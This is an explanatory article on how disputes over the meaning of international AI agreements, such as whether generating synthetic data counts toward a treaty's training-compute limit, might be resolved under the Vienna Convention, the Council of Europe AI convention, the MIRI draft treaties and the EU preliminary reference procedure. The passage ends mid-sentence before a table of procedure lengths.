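# Resolving Disputed Interpretations of International AI Agreements

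## What is a dispute about the meaning of an AI agreement?

In an international AI agreement, states accept common rules for building or using artificial intelligence. A dispute about its meaning arises when the people who have to apply the agreement disagree about what its text requires, even if they agree on every fact. Treaties on trade, weapons and human rights have long produced such disputes, and states have tried several procedures for settling them. The same disputes would arise under a *frontier AI treaty*, a binding agreement between states that limits or supervises the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty is in force, so examples of disputes under one are hypothetical, but governments have already given different answers to some of the questions that would come up.

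The states that sign a treaty are the first to interpret it. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires each party to perform its treaties in good faith, and a state cannot perform a treaty without deciding what it requires. Typically a parliament writes the obligations into a statute, a regulator issues guidance and orders under the statute, and a court hears complaints from the companies that receive the orders. All of them interpret the treaty before any international body hears of the matter, and often none ever does, because an international court can decide a case between states only if those states have consented. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in their commentary *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, treat national interpretation as unavoidable because nobody can draft a text that never gives rise to doubt or apply a rule without some prior understanding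 of its scope. National interpretations are not final, however. Under Article 27 a state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own law, so a state whose supreme court misreads the treaty is still in breach.

### An invented example

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. A legal limit stated in FLOP is called a *compute threshold*. The case is invented, but the figure comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). A developer uses 6 × 10²³ FLOP to update a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and another 7 × 10²³ FLOP to generate the data the model learns from. The developer has broken the limit only if generating data counts as training, which would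 bring the total to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Country A's regulator says it counts and orders the developer to stop, but Country B's regulator disagrees. The developer, which has data centres in both countries, sues in A.

The arithmetic behind these numbers explains why the regulators can disagree. An American export rule published in January 2025 sets out the usual count (Federal Register, 2025). A model performs about two operations per parameter when it processes a piece of data (a "forward pass"), and the training software performs about four more when it calculates how to correct the parameters (a "backward pass"). So a model with 10 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Writing text takes only forward passes. If a second model with 35 billion parameters wrote all 10 trillion tokens, it used about 2 × 3.5 ×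 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and none of its own parameters changed. B's regulator sees this as a finished model doing ordinary work, while A's regulator sees it as most of the computation used to make the new model.

Real regulators have also had to choose a counting rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute used to generate training data if the data are not publicly accessible. This includes discarded output, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. The guidelines exclude the generation of publicly accessible data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other data on the internet. The American rule excluded the collection and curation of data. It counted data generation only if more than ten per cent of the training operations involved unpublished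 data from a single model. In that case, if the model's parameters were also unpublished, the rule added the operations used to train that model.

If the data in the invented case stays private, both rules support country A but give different totals. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train a parent model in distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Suppose the 35-billion-parameter generator was trained on 4 trillion tokens and never published. The American method then adds 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of more than 2 × 10²⁴, while the European total stays at 1.3 × 10²⁴. (The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the American rule, so this compares methods, not current law.) If the developer had published the data, both methods would give 6 × 10²³ and the run would be legal under either.

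### The rules for reading a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention, which entered into force in 1980, set out international law's standard method for arguing about such a question. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. International courts still treat these articles as customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them whether or not they joined the convention.

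The opening sentence of Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, following the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose (Villiger, 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). These elements belong to one operation, so a court must consider all of them, not only the dictionary meaning of the terms.

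The ordinary meaning of "training" favours country B. People who work with these systems use the word for the process that changes a model's parameters. BIS, the bureau that runs American export controls, describes training in one guidance document as "feeding large quantities of data into the model while using optimization algorithms". This description implies that the data already exist when training starts. But the same bureau wrote the export rule that counts generation, so a definition in a footnote should not be given too much weight.

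Context covers the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes, and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded it. If the treaty mentions "training" in one article and "data generation" in another, B can argue that the drafters treated them as separate activities. A can argue that the drafters wanted the larger total if an annex requires developers to report all compute that contributes to a model's abilities.

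A's best argument comes from the treaty's object and purpose. States would limit training compute to limit what the resulting systems can do. If the compute used to generate data doesn't count, a developer can use 10²⁵ FLOP to produce and filter excellent data, train on it with just under 10²⁴, and still comply. B can reply, with some force, that almost any extra restriction would serve the purpose of a restrictive treaty, and that the parties accepted only this limit. A court can use purpose to choose between meanings that the words can bear, but not to add a new rule.

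Article 31 also requires a reader to take account of what the parties did after concluding the treaty. If all of them later agree that generation counts, their agreement is an *authentic interpretation*, meaning one that carries the parties' own authority. Their practice in applying the treaty also matters if it shows agreement among them. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, set out how to identify both in its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), which the UN General Assembly welcomed. In the invented case, this part of the method does not help, because A and B have done opposite things from the start. Practice would count for more if B's regulator had included generation in its published totals for five years without anyone objecting and then changed its mind.

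Under Article 31, a reader must also consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties. A term can also carry a special meaning if the parties intended one, so A could try to show that the negotiators gave "training run" a wider meaning than engineers do.

Article 32 allows a court to use supplementary material, above all the negotiating record, to confirm a meaning it has already reached, or to find one when the ordinary method leaves the text ambiguous or produces an absurd result. A record showing that B proposed an express exclusion for data generation and failed to get it would badly weaken B's case. But negotiators of security treaties often keep their records secret, and a judge in country A may never see them.

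Article 33 deals with treaties that have several authentic languages. Each version has equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise, and readers presume that the terms mean the same in each. Suppose one version uses the word "training" and another uses a phrase closer to "producing a model". If the ordinary method cannot remove the difference, the court must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the two texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose. That would help A. A regulator who reads only the version in their own language may not notice the difference.

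B has the better case on the text alone. But A's argument from the agreement's purpose is strong enough that a competent court could rule either way, and a definition or an annex could make the difference. The Vienna rules constrain interpretation but don't guarantee a single result, so two regulators can both apply them in good faith and reach different conclusions.

### Interpretation, application, fact-finding and amendment

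When country A complains that country B "is allowing illegal training runs", it could mean several things, and a body that can resolve one kind of complaint may be unable to resolve the others.

*Interpretation* means deciding what a rule means, such as whether "training run" includes generating the data the model learns from. A central interpreter can answer this question without knowing who the developer is, and the answer will apply to every later case that raises the same point.

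*Application* means deciding whether the facts fall under the rule. Once the A court knows that generation counts, it must still decide whether this developer's 7 × 10²³ FLOP belong to this run. The developer may have generated the data for an earlier model and then reused them, or discarded most of them after an experiment failed. The European Commission excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards, but includes rejected samples from a batch that the developer used. A national court can decide such points from the evidence before it.

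Whether a question is one of interpretation or application depends on how it is phrased. "Do rejected samples count?" is a general question about meaning, but answering "Do samples count if a developer in the following eleven circumstances rejected them?" practically decides the case. A central interpreter that accepts such narrow questions can take over a national court's job.

*Fact-finding* establishes what happened, including whether the run took place, how many chips it used and how long it lasted. One method in the Commission's guidelines estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time in use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. With Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, 6 × 10²³ FLOP takes about 337,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running for two weeks. If the developer has hidden the chips or falsified the logs, the dispute needs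 inspectors rather than an interpretation of the word "training". Even honest figures are rough. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so for a figure of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP the accepted range is 0.91 to 1.69 × 10²⁴. A and B could therefore agree completely on what counts and still disagree about whether the developer exceeded the limit.

*Amendment* changes the rule. The parties decide, under whatever procedure the treaty sets, whether to lower the limit now that developers get more out of each operation, or whether to cover generation if the present text leaves it out. An interpreter who makes these decisions imposes an obligation that the losing state never accepted.

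The border between interpretation and amendment is the politically dangerous one, because a ruling on meaning can have the same practical effect as an amendment. If generating data counts toward the limit, a developer that spends 7 × 10²³ FLOP on it has only 3 × 10²³ left for updating parameters, half of what the developer in the example used. B would say that the interpreter had cut the limit, and A would say that the limit had always applied this way. The International Law Commission presumes that parties who agree on a reading mean to interpret their treaty, not change it, but a central interpreter who rules against B cannot point to B's agreement.

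A central interpreter can settle what an agreement means and guide national bodies in applying that meaning. It cannot find hidden chips, and it should let the parties choose the limit.

### Why readings diverge, and why it matters more under distrust

Parties sometimes read an agreement differently out of bad faith, but other causes are probably more common. National regulators start from the definitions in their own statutes and languages, and they hear from different companies. The technology also changes after the drafters have finished. The Commission declined to write an exhaustive list of what counts as training compute because the methods are so varied and change so fast. A treaty's drafters would face the same difficulty, and they would also be tempted to leave hard points vague to get signatures.

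Some of this divergence is harmless. If two countries read a customs treaty differently, one of them loses some revenue until the dispute is settled. But under a frontier AI treaty, the looser reading lets developers in B build systems that developers in A may not build, and their lead may outlast the dispute. A's government sees training runs that it believes the treaty bans, while B's government says, perhaps sincerely, that the treaty allows them. Outsiders can't tell whether B is sincere, and A has some reason to suspect a pretext. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the exploitation of legal loopholes, by states or by their AI agents, among the main hurdles for agreements on advanced AI.

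A then has three poor options. It can hold its own developers to the strict reading, and either fall behind or see them move their work to B. It can adopt B's reading, in which case the most permissive regulator sets the limit for everyone. Or it can treat B as a violator and retaliate, which may wreck the treaty over a point the drafters could have settled in a sentence.

One remedy is to let the court in A seek an answer from outside both countries. In a *preliminary reference*, a national body (the *referring body*) pauses a case and asks a central body (the *answering body*) what a shared rule means. The referring body then uses the answer to decide the case itself. National courts in the European Union refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice this way. In the invented case, the court in A would ask whether generating data is part of a training run, and would then uphold or cancel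 the regulator's order. The answer would ease tensions between A and B only if B's regulator followed it too.

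## What do existing AI agreements and draft treaties say about disputed meanings?

No AI agreement that states have signed so far sets up a body that the court in country A could ask about a disputed meaning. The main binding treaty on AI leaves disagreements about its meaning to talks between governments. Two drafts of a frontier AI treaty send disagreements to a council of states, but in the newer draft the United States and China could probably each stop the council from finding that they had broken the treaty.

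### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention has no compute threshold and does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing could interfere with rights or democracy. The invented training run would therefore probably fall outside it, but the convention still shows what kind of dispute clause governments have been willing to sign in this field.

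That clause, Article 29, is one sentence long. Parties that disagree about how to interpret or apply the convention must try to settle the matter peacefully. They can negotiate, agree on another method, or turn to the Conference of the Parties, where representatives of all the parties meet. The clause sets no deadline, gives no court jurisdiction, and provides no next step if the talks fail.

The Conference can also make recommendations about what the convention means, but nothing in the text makes them binding. A recommendation might count as an authentic interpretation under the Vienna rules, but only if every party supported it. The convention requires consensus to adopt the Conference's rules of procedure but sets no voting rule for recommendations. A single party can't force a meeting. It has to persuade the Secretary General that one is necessary, or get a majority of the parties or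 the Committee of Ministers to request one.

Article 23 has the Conference help settle disputes "related to the application" of the convention but does not mention interpretation. A government that wanted to keep a question of meaning away from the Conference could rely on that omission. The argument looks weak, because Article 29 covers disputes over both interpretation and application and sends them to the Conference through Article 23. The omission appears in both the English and French texts, which have equal authority.

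The drafters let parties interpret some terms differently. Article 14 of the convention covers remedies for people whose rights an AI system has affected, and one of its duties applies only to decisions "substantially informed" by the system. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary published with the convention, leaves each party to define that phrase in line with its human rights obligations. If an official sees an AI system's risk score and then rejects a benefits claim, one country could apply the duty because the official saw the score, while another could require evidence that the official relied on it. Both could be complying with the convention, so a central interpreter would have no error to correct.

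Article 3 gives parties a similar choice about private companies. They can apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and they can change their choice at any time. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. This flexibility makes sense when each government mainly owes duties to people under its own authority. In a treaty that limits training compute, it would leave the limit with little effect, because each state could choose how much its developers may train.

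A party can leave the convention by denouncing it at any time, without giving a reason. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the Secretary General received the notice, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. A government that expected the Conference to reject its reading could plausibly leave before the Conference met.

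### The convention's status, and the US–China dialogue

The convention was not in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union made in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe announcement, 2026). The EU's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state. Even if four member states had ratified on 15 November 2026, the convention would have entered into force only on 1 March 2027, because a three-month waiting period applies. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

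The EU's ratification followed a European Parliament vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU joined in its own name, and none of its member states is listed as a separate signatory. If that remains so, a disagreement between a French and a German regulator will not be a dispute between parties, so Article 29 will not apply. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act, whose meaning the EU's courts can settle.

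The United States and China have a much less detailed arrangement. After a summit between their presidents, the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said it valued the United States' use of the term. The next exchange was due by November.

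Talks and an incident channel may help each government understand what the other means, but they don't give a regulator a rule to apply or a court anyone to consult about a disputed term. The two names do no harm in a dialogue, but if the two governments signed a ban on superintelligence, they would need to know whether they agreed on what the word means.

### Definitions in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a proposal for such a ban. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²². They argue in their commentary that numerical caps prevent the disputes that vague language produces. This is partly right, since whether one number is larger than another is not open to interpretation. But a cap also needs a rule about what to count, and the draft's definitions leave some hard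 cases open.

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. That favours country B in the invented dispute, because generating the data changed no parameters. But the definition also covers "iterative self-play", in which a model learns from data that it produces as it trains. A developer using self-play would probably have to count generating the data as part of the run, while a developer who gets similar data from a separate model might not. Country A could also cite another definition, which lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", but that definition serves a different purpose and doesn't settle what a training run includes.

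A second problem concerns *post-training*, the further training a model receives after its initial pre-training. Article IV of the draft prohibits any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Suppose that, after the treaty enters into force, a developer uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train a new model and another 5 × 10²³ to fine-tune it. The total, 8 × 10²³, is below the main limit, but the fine-tuning alone is five times the post-training limit. The developer has broken the treaty as written, but according to the commentary, the lower limit is meant for models that existed before the treaty, so the developer has done nothing wrong.

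Under the Vienna rules, the plain wording of the prohibition would probably outweigh the commentary. The developer would answer that the definition itself gives older models as its example. Scher and colleagues describe the draft as illustrative and their numbers as guesses, so it would be unfair to call this a serious defect in their proposal. A sentence in an annex would fix it, but a negotiated treaty would contain many similar ambiguities, and its drafters would miss some.

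A developer that misread the post-training limit and exceeded it could be presumed to be trying to create artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Under Article II, development that breaks the limits in Article IV without authorization "shall be assumed" to have that aim.

### How the draft handles a dispute

The agreement's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, sets policy and oversees a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General. The technical body tracks chips, coordinates verification and proposes changes to technical definitions.

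The draft often avoids the need for a ruling on training that developers declare in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. If the American inspector counts data generation and the Chinese inspector doesn't, the run cannot start. In practice, the stricter reading applies, at least until somebody challenges the refusal. This protects the treaty's purpose, but it also lets an inspector reject a rival's lawful project based on a doubtful reading.

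Article XI sets out the formal procedure. Any party can raise a concern about another party, including over an "ambiguous situation", and must share it with the Director-General and the Council. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to provide clarification. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

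The five-day deadline for clarification is half that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, but a large training run could still exceed the limit before the clarification arrives. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips working at half their peak speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days and pass twice that limit within five. The inspectors should prevent this at a declared site, but a dispute about an undeclared one would be hard to settle in time.

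The Council's decision has no deadline. Scher and colleagues write that they chose short time limits in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the draft's limits apply only to the accused state's replies, so a party could receive a prompt explanation it doesn't believe and then wait months for the ruling.

### Can the accused state block a finding?

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council, but the draft doesn't define "proactive". If finding a violation is a proactive decision, the United States and China can each block a finding against itself.

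A decision on a complaint is arguably not "proactive", because the Council is reacting to the complaint. The word must exclude some decisions, or the drafters had no reason to include it. The next sentence provides that without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted", which sounds like a rule for new policies, not for judgments about past conduct. The draft also requires consensus separately for surprise inspections of suspected sites and for amendments, which would be redundant if the general rule already covered everything the Council does.

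On the other hand, a finding that leads to sanctions or the loss of hardware is hardly passive, and Article III doesn't specify how the Council should take decisions that aren't proactive. The design also gives each member a veto over the technical body. Two governments that insisted on a veto over technical definitions would be unlikely to have agreed to let a rival declare them in breach. On balance, consensus seems the slightly more likely reading.

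With two members, it may not matter whether a finding counts as "proactive". Even if it doesn't and an ordinary majority is enough, a majority of two is two, so the accused state can still block the finding by voting against it. The result changes only if the accused state can't vote, which would leave the accuser to decide its own case alone. Neither government would be likely to accept that, and the draft has no rule that excludes a state from voting in its own dispute. If the Council later grew to five members, a majority would be three, and the meaning of "proactive" would decide real cases. The Council would then have to interpret its own voting rule before it could rule on the meaning of other terms.

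Parties other than the United States and China have no vote on the Council, though it may invite selected parties to join its debates. If the two members agree that a third country has broken the treaty, that country cannot vote against the finding. If it complains about one of the two, the accused can probably block a finding. The two members can also amend the treaty by consensus, without the agreement of the other parties. The line between interpretation and amendment gives those parties little protection, because the Council can adopt as an amendment whatever it could not justify as an interpretation.

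Even if a finding is blocked, Article XII lets an individual party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These include cyber attacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and outside emergencies a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the party does not need a finding from the Executive Council, which reviews the action only afterwards. At that point, the state that acted could presumably block a finding against itself too.

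The presumption in Article II makes this worse. Suppose the two powers disagree about the post-training limit, and a Chinese company completes the fine-tuning run described above without authorization. The United States raises a concern, China replies that the lower limit covers only older models, and the Council deadlocks. The United States can then argue that the run broke Article IV, that it must therefore be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, and that the United States may act to stop it. China would reply, correctly, that a modest fine-tuning run doesn't make an attack necessary or proportionate, but the draft provides no impartial body to rule on this. A dispute about a definition could therefore end with each side claiming that the treaty supports it in using or resisting force.

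Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. An interpreter would not change that, but an answer from a body that neither side controlled would at least make it harder to present an attack as ordinary enforcement of an agreed rule.

### Changing the rule without settling its meaning

When delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can get around a deadlock by immediately changing the compute thresholds, the size at which a group of chips needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any Council member can veto approval.

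This power could make a dispute irrelevant for a month. If A and B disagree about whether data generation counts, the Director-General could lower the limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer in the invented case used 6 × 10²³ FLOP on updating its model's parameters alone, so a similar run would be illegal on either reading. But the original question would remain unanswered, and it would matter again on the thirty-first day, when the developer could restart.

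The draft leaves the limits of this emergency power unclear. Each Council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but the emergency provision keeps a change in effect for thirty days and mentions the veto only for the period afterward. A government that disliked the change would argue that it could use its veto on the first day. The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General may reissue the same change when it expires. Both gaps matter because a Director-General who could renew emergency changes indefinitely would be setting the treaty's limits.

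### What the earlier draft did differently

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same definition of a training run and nearly the same dispute article, but it puts a different body in charge. Its drafters caution that they are not well versed in international law.

| Provision | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
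|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Finding of a violation | Majority | No express rule; probably consensus |
| Surprise inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of members present and voting, if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus | Council approval, with a veto for each member |
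| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 days without a reply counts as approval, unless the agency extends its review | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

Under the earlier version, no single state could block a finding. If all fifteen members voted, eight could find that China or the United States had broken the treaty. With only the quorum of ten voting, six votes might be enough if "majority" means a majority of those voting. But the draft uses "present and voting" for emergency changes and not for findings of violation, so the losing side could argue that eight votes are always necessary.

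Majority voting solves the deadlock but doesn't make the Council a neutral interpreter. Its fifteen members are governments, and even when they consult a technical secretariat first, they would vote on the meaning of "training run" knowing which country's developers would benefit. A government might well choose a wrong interpretation to hurt a rival or protect an ally.

### Can a national court or regulator ask?

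None of these texts lets a national court or regulator make a preliminary reference. The Council of Europe convention requires each party to have independent mechanisms that oversee compliance, but it gives those mechanisms no way to bring questions to the Conference of the Parties. In both draft treaties, only a party can start the dispute procedure, so in practice a government must decide to complain about another government.

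Article VIII of both drafts comes closest to a reference procedure. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, interprets the boundaries of restricted research and responds to questions from researchers, organizations and parties. A national regulator could reasonably claim to be an "organization", and perhaps a court could too. So a regulator deciding whether a new training method was prohibited research could probably get an answer from the division.

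That would be useful, but it falls well short of a preliminary reference. The provision covers research, so it would not cover a question about whether data generation belongs to a training run. The division has no deadline for its answer, and nobody has to pause a case while waiting. The drafts also don't require a court to follow the division's answer, or a regulator in another country to adopt the same reading. The division can also change the boundary under the procedure for changing technical definitions, so a court that asked what the rule meant when a researcher did the disputed work might be told what the division would like the rule to be now.

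On the training limit, the judge in country A would have to decide alone or persuade A's foreign ministry to raise a concern with B. The ministry could refuse for reasons unrelated to the case, such as a trade negotiation. If it agreed, the first explanation of the disputed words would come from B's government, which has already taken a side.

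## How does a preliminary reference work in the European Union?

If country A belonged to the European Union and the disputed rule were EU law, its judge could send a question straight to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg without involving the foreign ministry. Article 267 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, one of the EU's two founding treaties, allows national courts to do this. A Dutch court sent the first such question in 1961. The European Parliament's briefing *Preliminary reference procedure* lists the purposes as helping national courts with interpretation, keeping EU law uniform, and checking whether the EU's own acts are valid.

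### One reference from start to finish

*Centro Petroli Roma*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 11 June 2026, began as a dispute about a fuel depot. The Court sets out the history in its digest of that month's judgments. An Italian company held a licence for a tax warehouse, where fuel can be stored before anyone pays excise duty on it. The authorities suspended the licence because the company did not meet Italian requirements, which included showing that the depot served "actual operational and supply needs". The company sued, lost, and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. It argued that an EU directive ruled out such requirements, and asked the judges to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

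A party can ask for a reference, but only the national court can make one, and only if it needs the answer to decide the case. The national court then stays the case and drafts the request. The Court of Justice's rules of procedure require the request to describe the facts and the relevant national law and to explain why the national court needs an answer. The Court of Justice takes no evidence of its own about the dispute, so a badly drafted request can fail.

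During the stay, the national court can continue with steps that the answer will not affect, and it can make interim orders. In *Factortame* (1990), the Court of Justice held that British judges had to be able to suspend an Act of Parliament while they waited for an answer. *Zuckerfabrik* (1991) lets a national court suspend a measure based on an EU regulation of doubtful validity, but only to prevent serious and irreparable damage. In the invented AI case, the interim order might matter more than the final ruling. The developer could permanently lose its lead if the court left the regulator's ban in place, or finish training before the answer arrived if the court lifted it.

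Next, the Court of Justice translates the request and sends it to the parties, the European Commission and the government of every member state. They have two months to submit written observations, so a government can argue for its own reading in a case from another country, even if it is not a party. In the invented case, the governments of A and B could both do so, and B could not complain later that it had no chance to be heard. The Court may hold a hearing. If the case raises a new point of law, an advocate general, who is a member of the Court but not one of its judges, usually publishes a recommended answer. The judges then deliver a single judgment without dissents.

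In *Centro Petroli Roma*, the Court answered that member states may set conditions for tax warehouses if the conditions are a proportionate way to prevent evasion and abuse. It thought the Italian criteria suited that aim, but it told the Council of State to check whether officials really used the vague "needs" test to verify that a business was genuine, and whether less restrictive rules would work as well. After those checks, the Council of State decides what happens to the licence. The Court interprets EU law and the national court applies it, but the division is not clean, because the Court had already done a good part of the application by assessing the Italian criteria one by one.

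### Who counts as a "court or tribunal"?

Article 267 lets any "court or tribunal of a Member State" make a preliminary reference, but doesn't define the phrase. In *Dorsch Consult* (1997), the Court of Justice listed what it looks for: a permanent, independent body, established by law and with compulsory jurisdiction, which hears both sides and applies rules of law. The Court accepted that a German board supervising public contracts qualified, although the board's independence was debatable because it was attached to the federal cartel office.

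Arbitrators usually cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice. In *Nordsee* (1982), German shipping companies had agreed to pool European subsidies for building ships and then disagreed over the money. Their contract required arbitration, and the arbitrator referred a question to the Court. The Court refused to answer because the companies had chosen arbitration freely and the German authorities had no part in it. If one of the companies later challenged the award in a national court, that court could refer the question.

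*Miles* (2011) is closer to the situation of an international AI body. The European Schools, which mainly educate the children of EU staff, operate under a treaty between the EU and its member states. When the pound fell, teachers seconded from Britain took a pay dispute to the schools' Complaints Board, which referred questions to the Court. The Court agreed that the Board met all the *Dorsch* criteria, but the Court had no power to answer because the Board belonged to an international organisation and not to a member state. It suggested that the states could change the system if they wanted the Board to be able to refer questions. A dispute panel set up under an AI treaty would meet the same objection, even if every judge on it came from an EU country. The Benelux Court, which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg share, can refer questions because its proceedings are a step in cases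 before their national courts.

Regulators can also struggle to have their references accepted. The Court rejected references from the Greek competition authority in *Syfait* (2005) and the Spanish one in *Anesco* (2020). An AI regulator unsure which of two readings was right would probably have to pick one, issue its order and wait for someone to challenge it in court.

### Who may refer, and who must?

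Any court that passes the test, however junior, may refer a question, and a higher court cannot forbid it. A court of last instance, whose decision nobody can appeal, must refer if it needs the answer, because no other court in the country can correct its mistakes.

The Court of Justice softened this duty in *CILFIT* (1982), a dispute between Italian wool importers and the health ministry. VATupdate's *AG Bobek's opinion on the duty of national courts of last instance* (2021) lists the exceptions the case created. A court of last instance need not refer if the answer cannot affect the outcome, if the Court of Justice has already settled the point, or if the correct reading is obvious. The last exception was very demanding on paper. The national court had to be convinced that the reading would be equally obvious to the courts of other member states, and it had to compare the language versions,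 which no national court can realistically do now that there are 24.

Michal Bobek, then an advocate general, proposed a different test in 2021. A court of last instance would have to refer only if the case raised a general question of interpretation that had more than one reasonable answer and that existing case law did not resolve. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court's fifteen-judge Grand Chamber instead kept the old test with all its exceptions, but no longer expected a court to examine every language version. A court must still consider differences between versions that it knows about, and take particular care if other courts have disagreed on the point. If it refuses to refer, it must explain which exception applies and why. In the invented case, A's highest court could hardly call the meaning of "training" obvious after B's regulator had read the word the other way.

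*Centro Petroli Roma* concerns whether judges can be personally liable for refusing a reference. The Council of State thought the Italian rules complied with EU law, but it referred the case and asked how obvious an answer has to be before a court can decide without a reference. The Court explained this in December 2022 without interpreting the directive. The company asked for a reference again, and the Council of State sent a second one, noting that Italian law could make its judges personally liable if they refused. In its June 2026 judgment, the Court held that judges can be personally liable only in exceptional cases, such as a serious violation of the law or an arbitrary decision. Refusing a reference is not enough by itself if the judges give reasons.

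The judgment also relaxes what those reasons must show, so a court need not prove that other courts would reach the same interpretation. It must still justify its view that they too would find the answer obvious. Lawyers will probably argue about this thin distinction. The protection from liability seems more useful, because it removes a motive for referring questions defensively. The European Parliament notes that the state can still be liable. In *Commission v France* (2018), the Court found for the first time that a country had broken EU law because its highest administrative court had failed to refer a question.

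National courts have less freedom when they doubt that an EU act is valid. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), a German importer of binoculars challenged a Commission decision about customs duty. The Court of Justice held that a national court may find an EU act valid, but only the Court of Justice may declare it invalid. Otherwise a regulation could be void in Germany and still apply in France. Even a lower court must therefore refer the question if it thinks the act is invalid, and the *CILFIT* exception for obvious answers does not apply. Under a frontier AI treaty, the same rule would prevent one country's judges from cancelling a new compute threshold only for their own developers.

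### What the answer does to other courts

Formally, the answer binds the court that asked and any other court that hears the same case. According to the European Parliament's briefing, EU law has no doctrine of binding precedent, and the Court's authority is comparable to that of a supreme court in a civil-law country. In practice, a court elsewhere in the EU that disagrees with the answer is expected to send a new question, although some national supreme courts have openly defied the Court's rulings.

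A preliminary ruling can also override the hierarchy of national courts. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* describes a Slovak dispute over loans from a public housing fund. Slovakia's supreme court had ruled that consumer law did not apply to the fund, and national procedure required the regional court to follow that ruling. The regional court instead referred the question to the Court of Justice. On 9 July 2026, the Court answered that consumer law did cover such a fund, and that a lower court must disregard a higher court's ruling that conflicts with a preliminary ruling.

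An interpretation normally applies to the past as well. In *Denkavit* (1980), the Court explained that an interpretation clarifies what a rule has meant since the rule entered into force. The Court can limit this effect but rarely does. If it ruled in the invented case that data generation counts towards the limit, earlier runs that exceeded the limit once data generation was included would have been illegal all along, even if B's regulator had approved them. Governments would probably find such a ruling harder to accept than one that covered only future runs.

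### How many references, and how long do they take?

The Court of Justice registered 580 new references in 2025, the most in five years, and passed another 65 to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. These figures come from the Court's deputy registrar, Gaudissart, in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The accompanying tables from the Court of Justice of the European Union give the average length of the different procedures in months:

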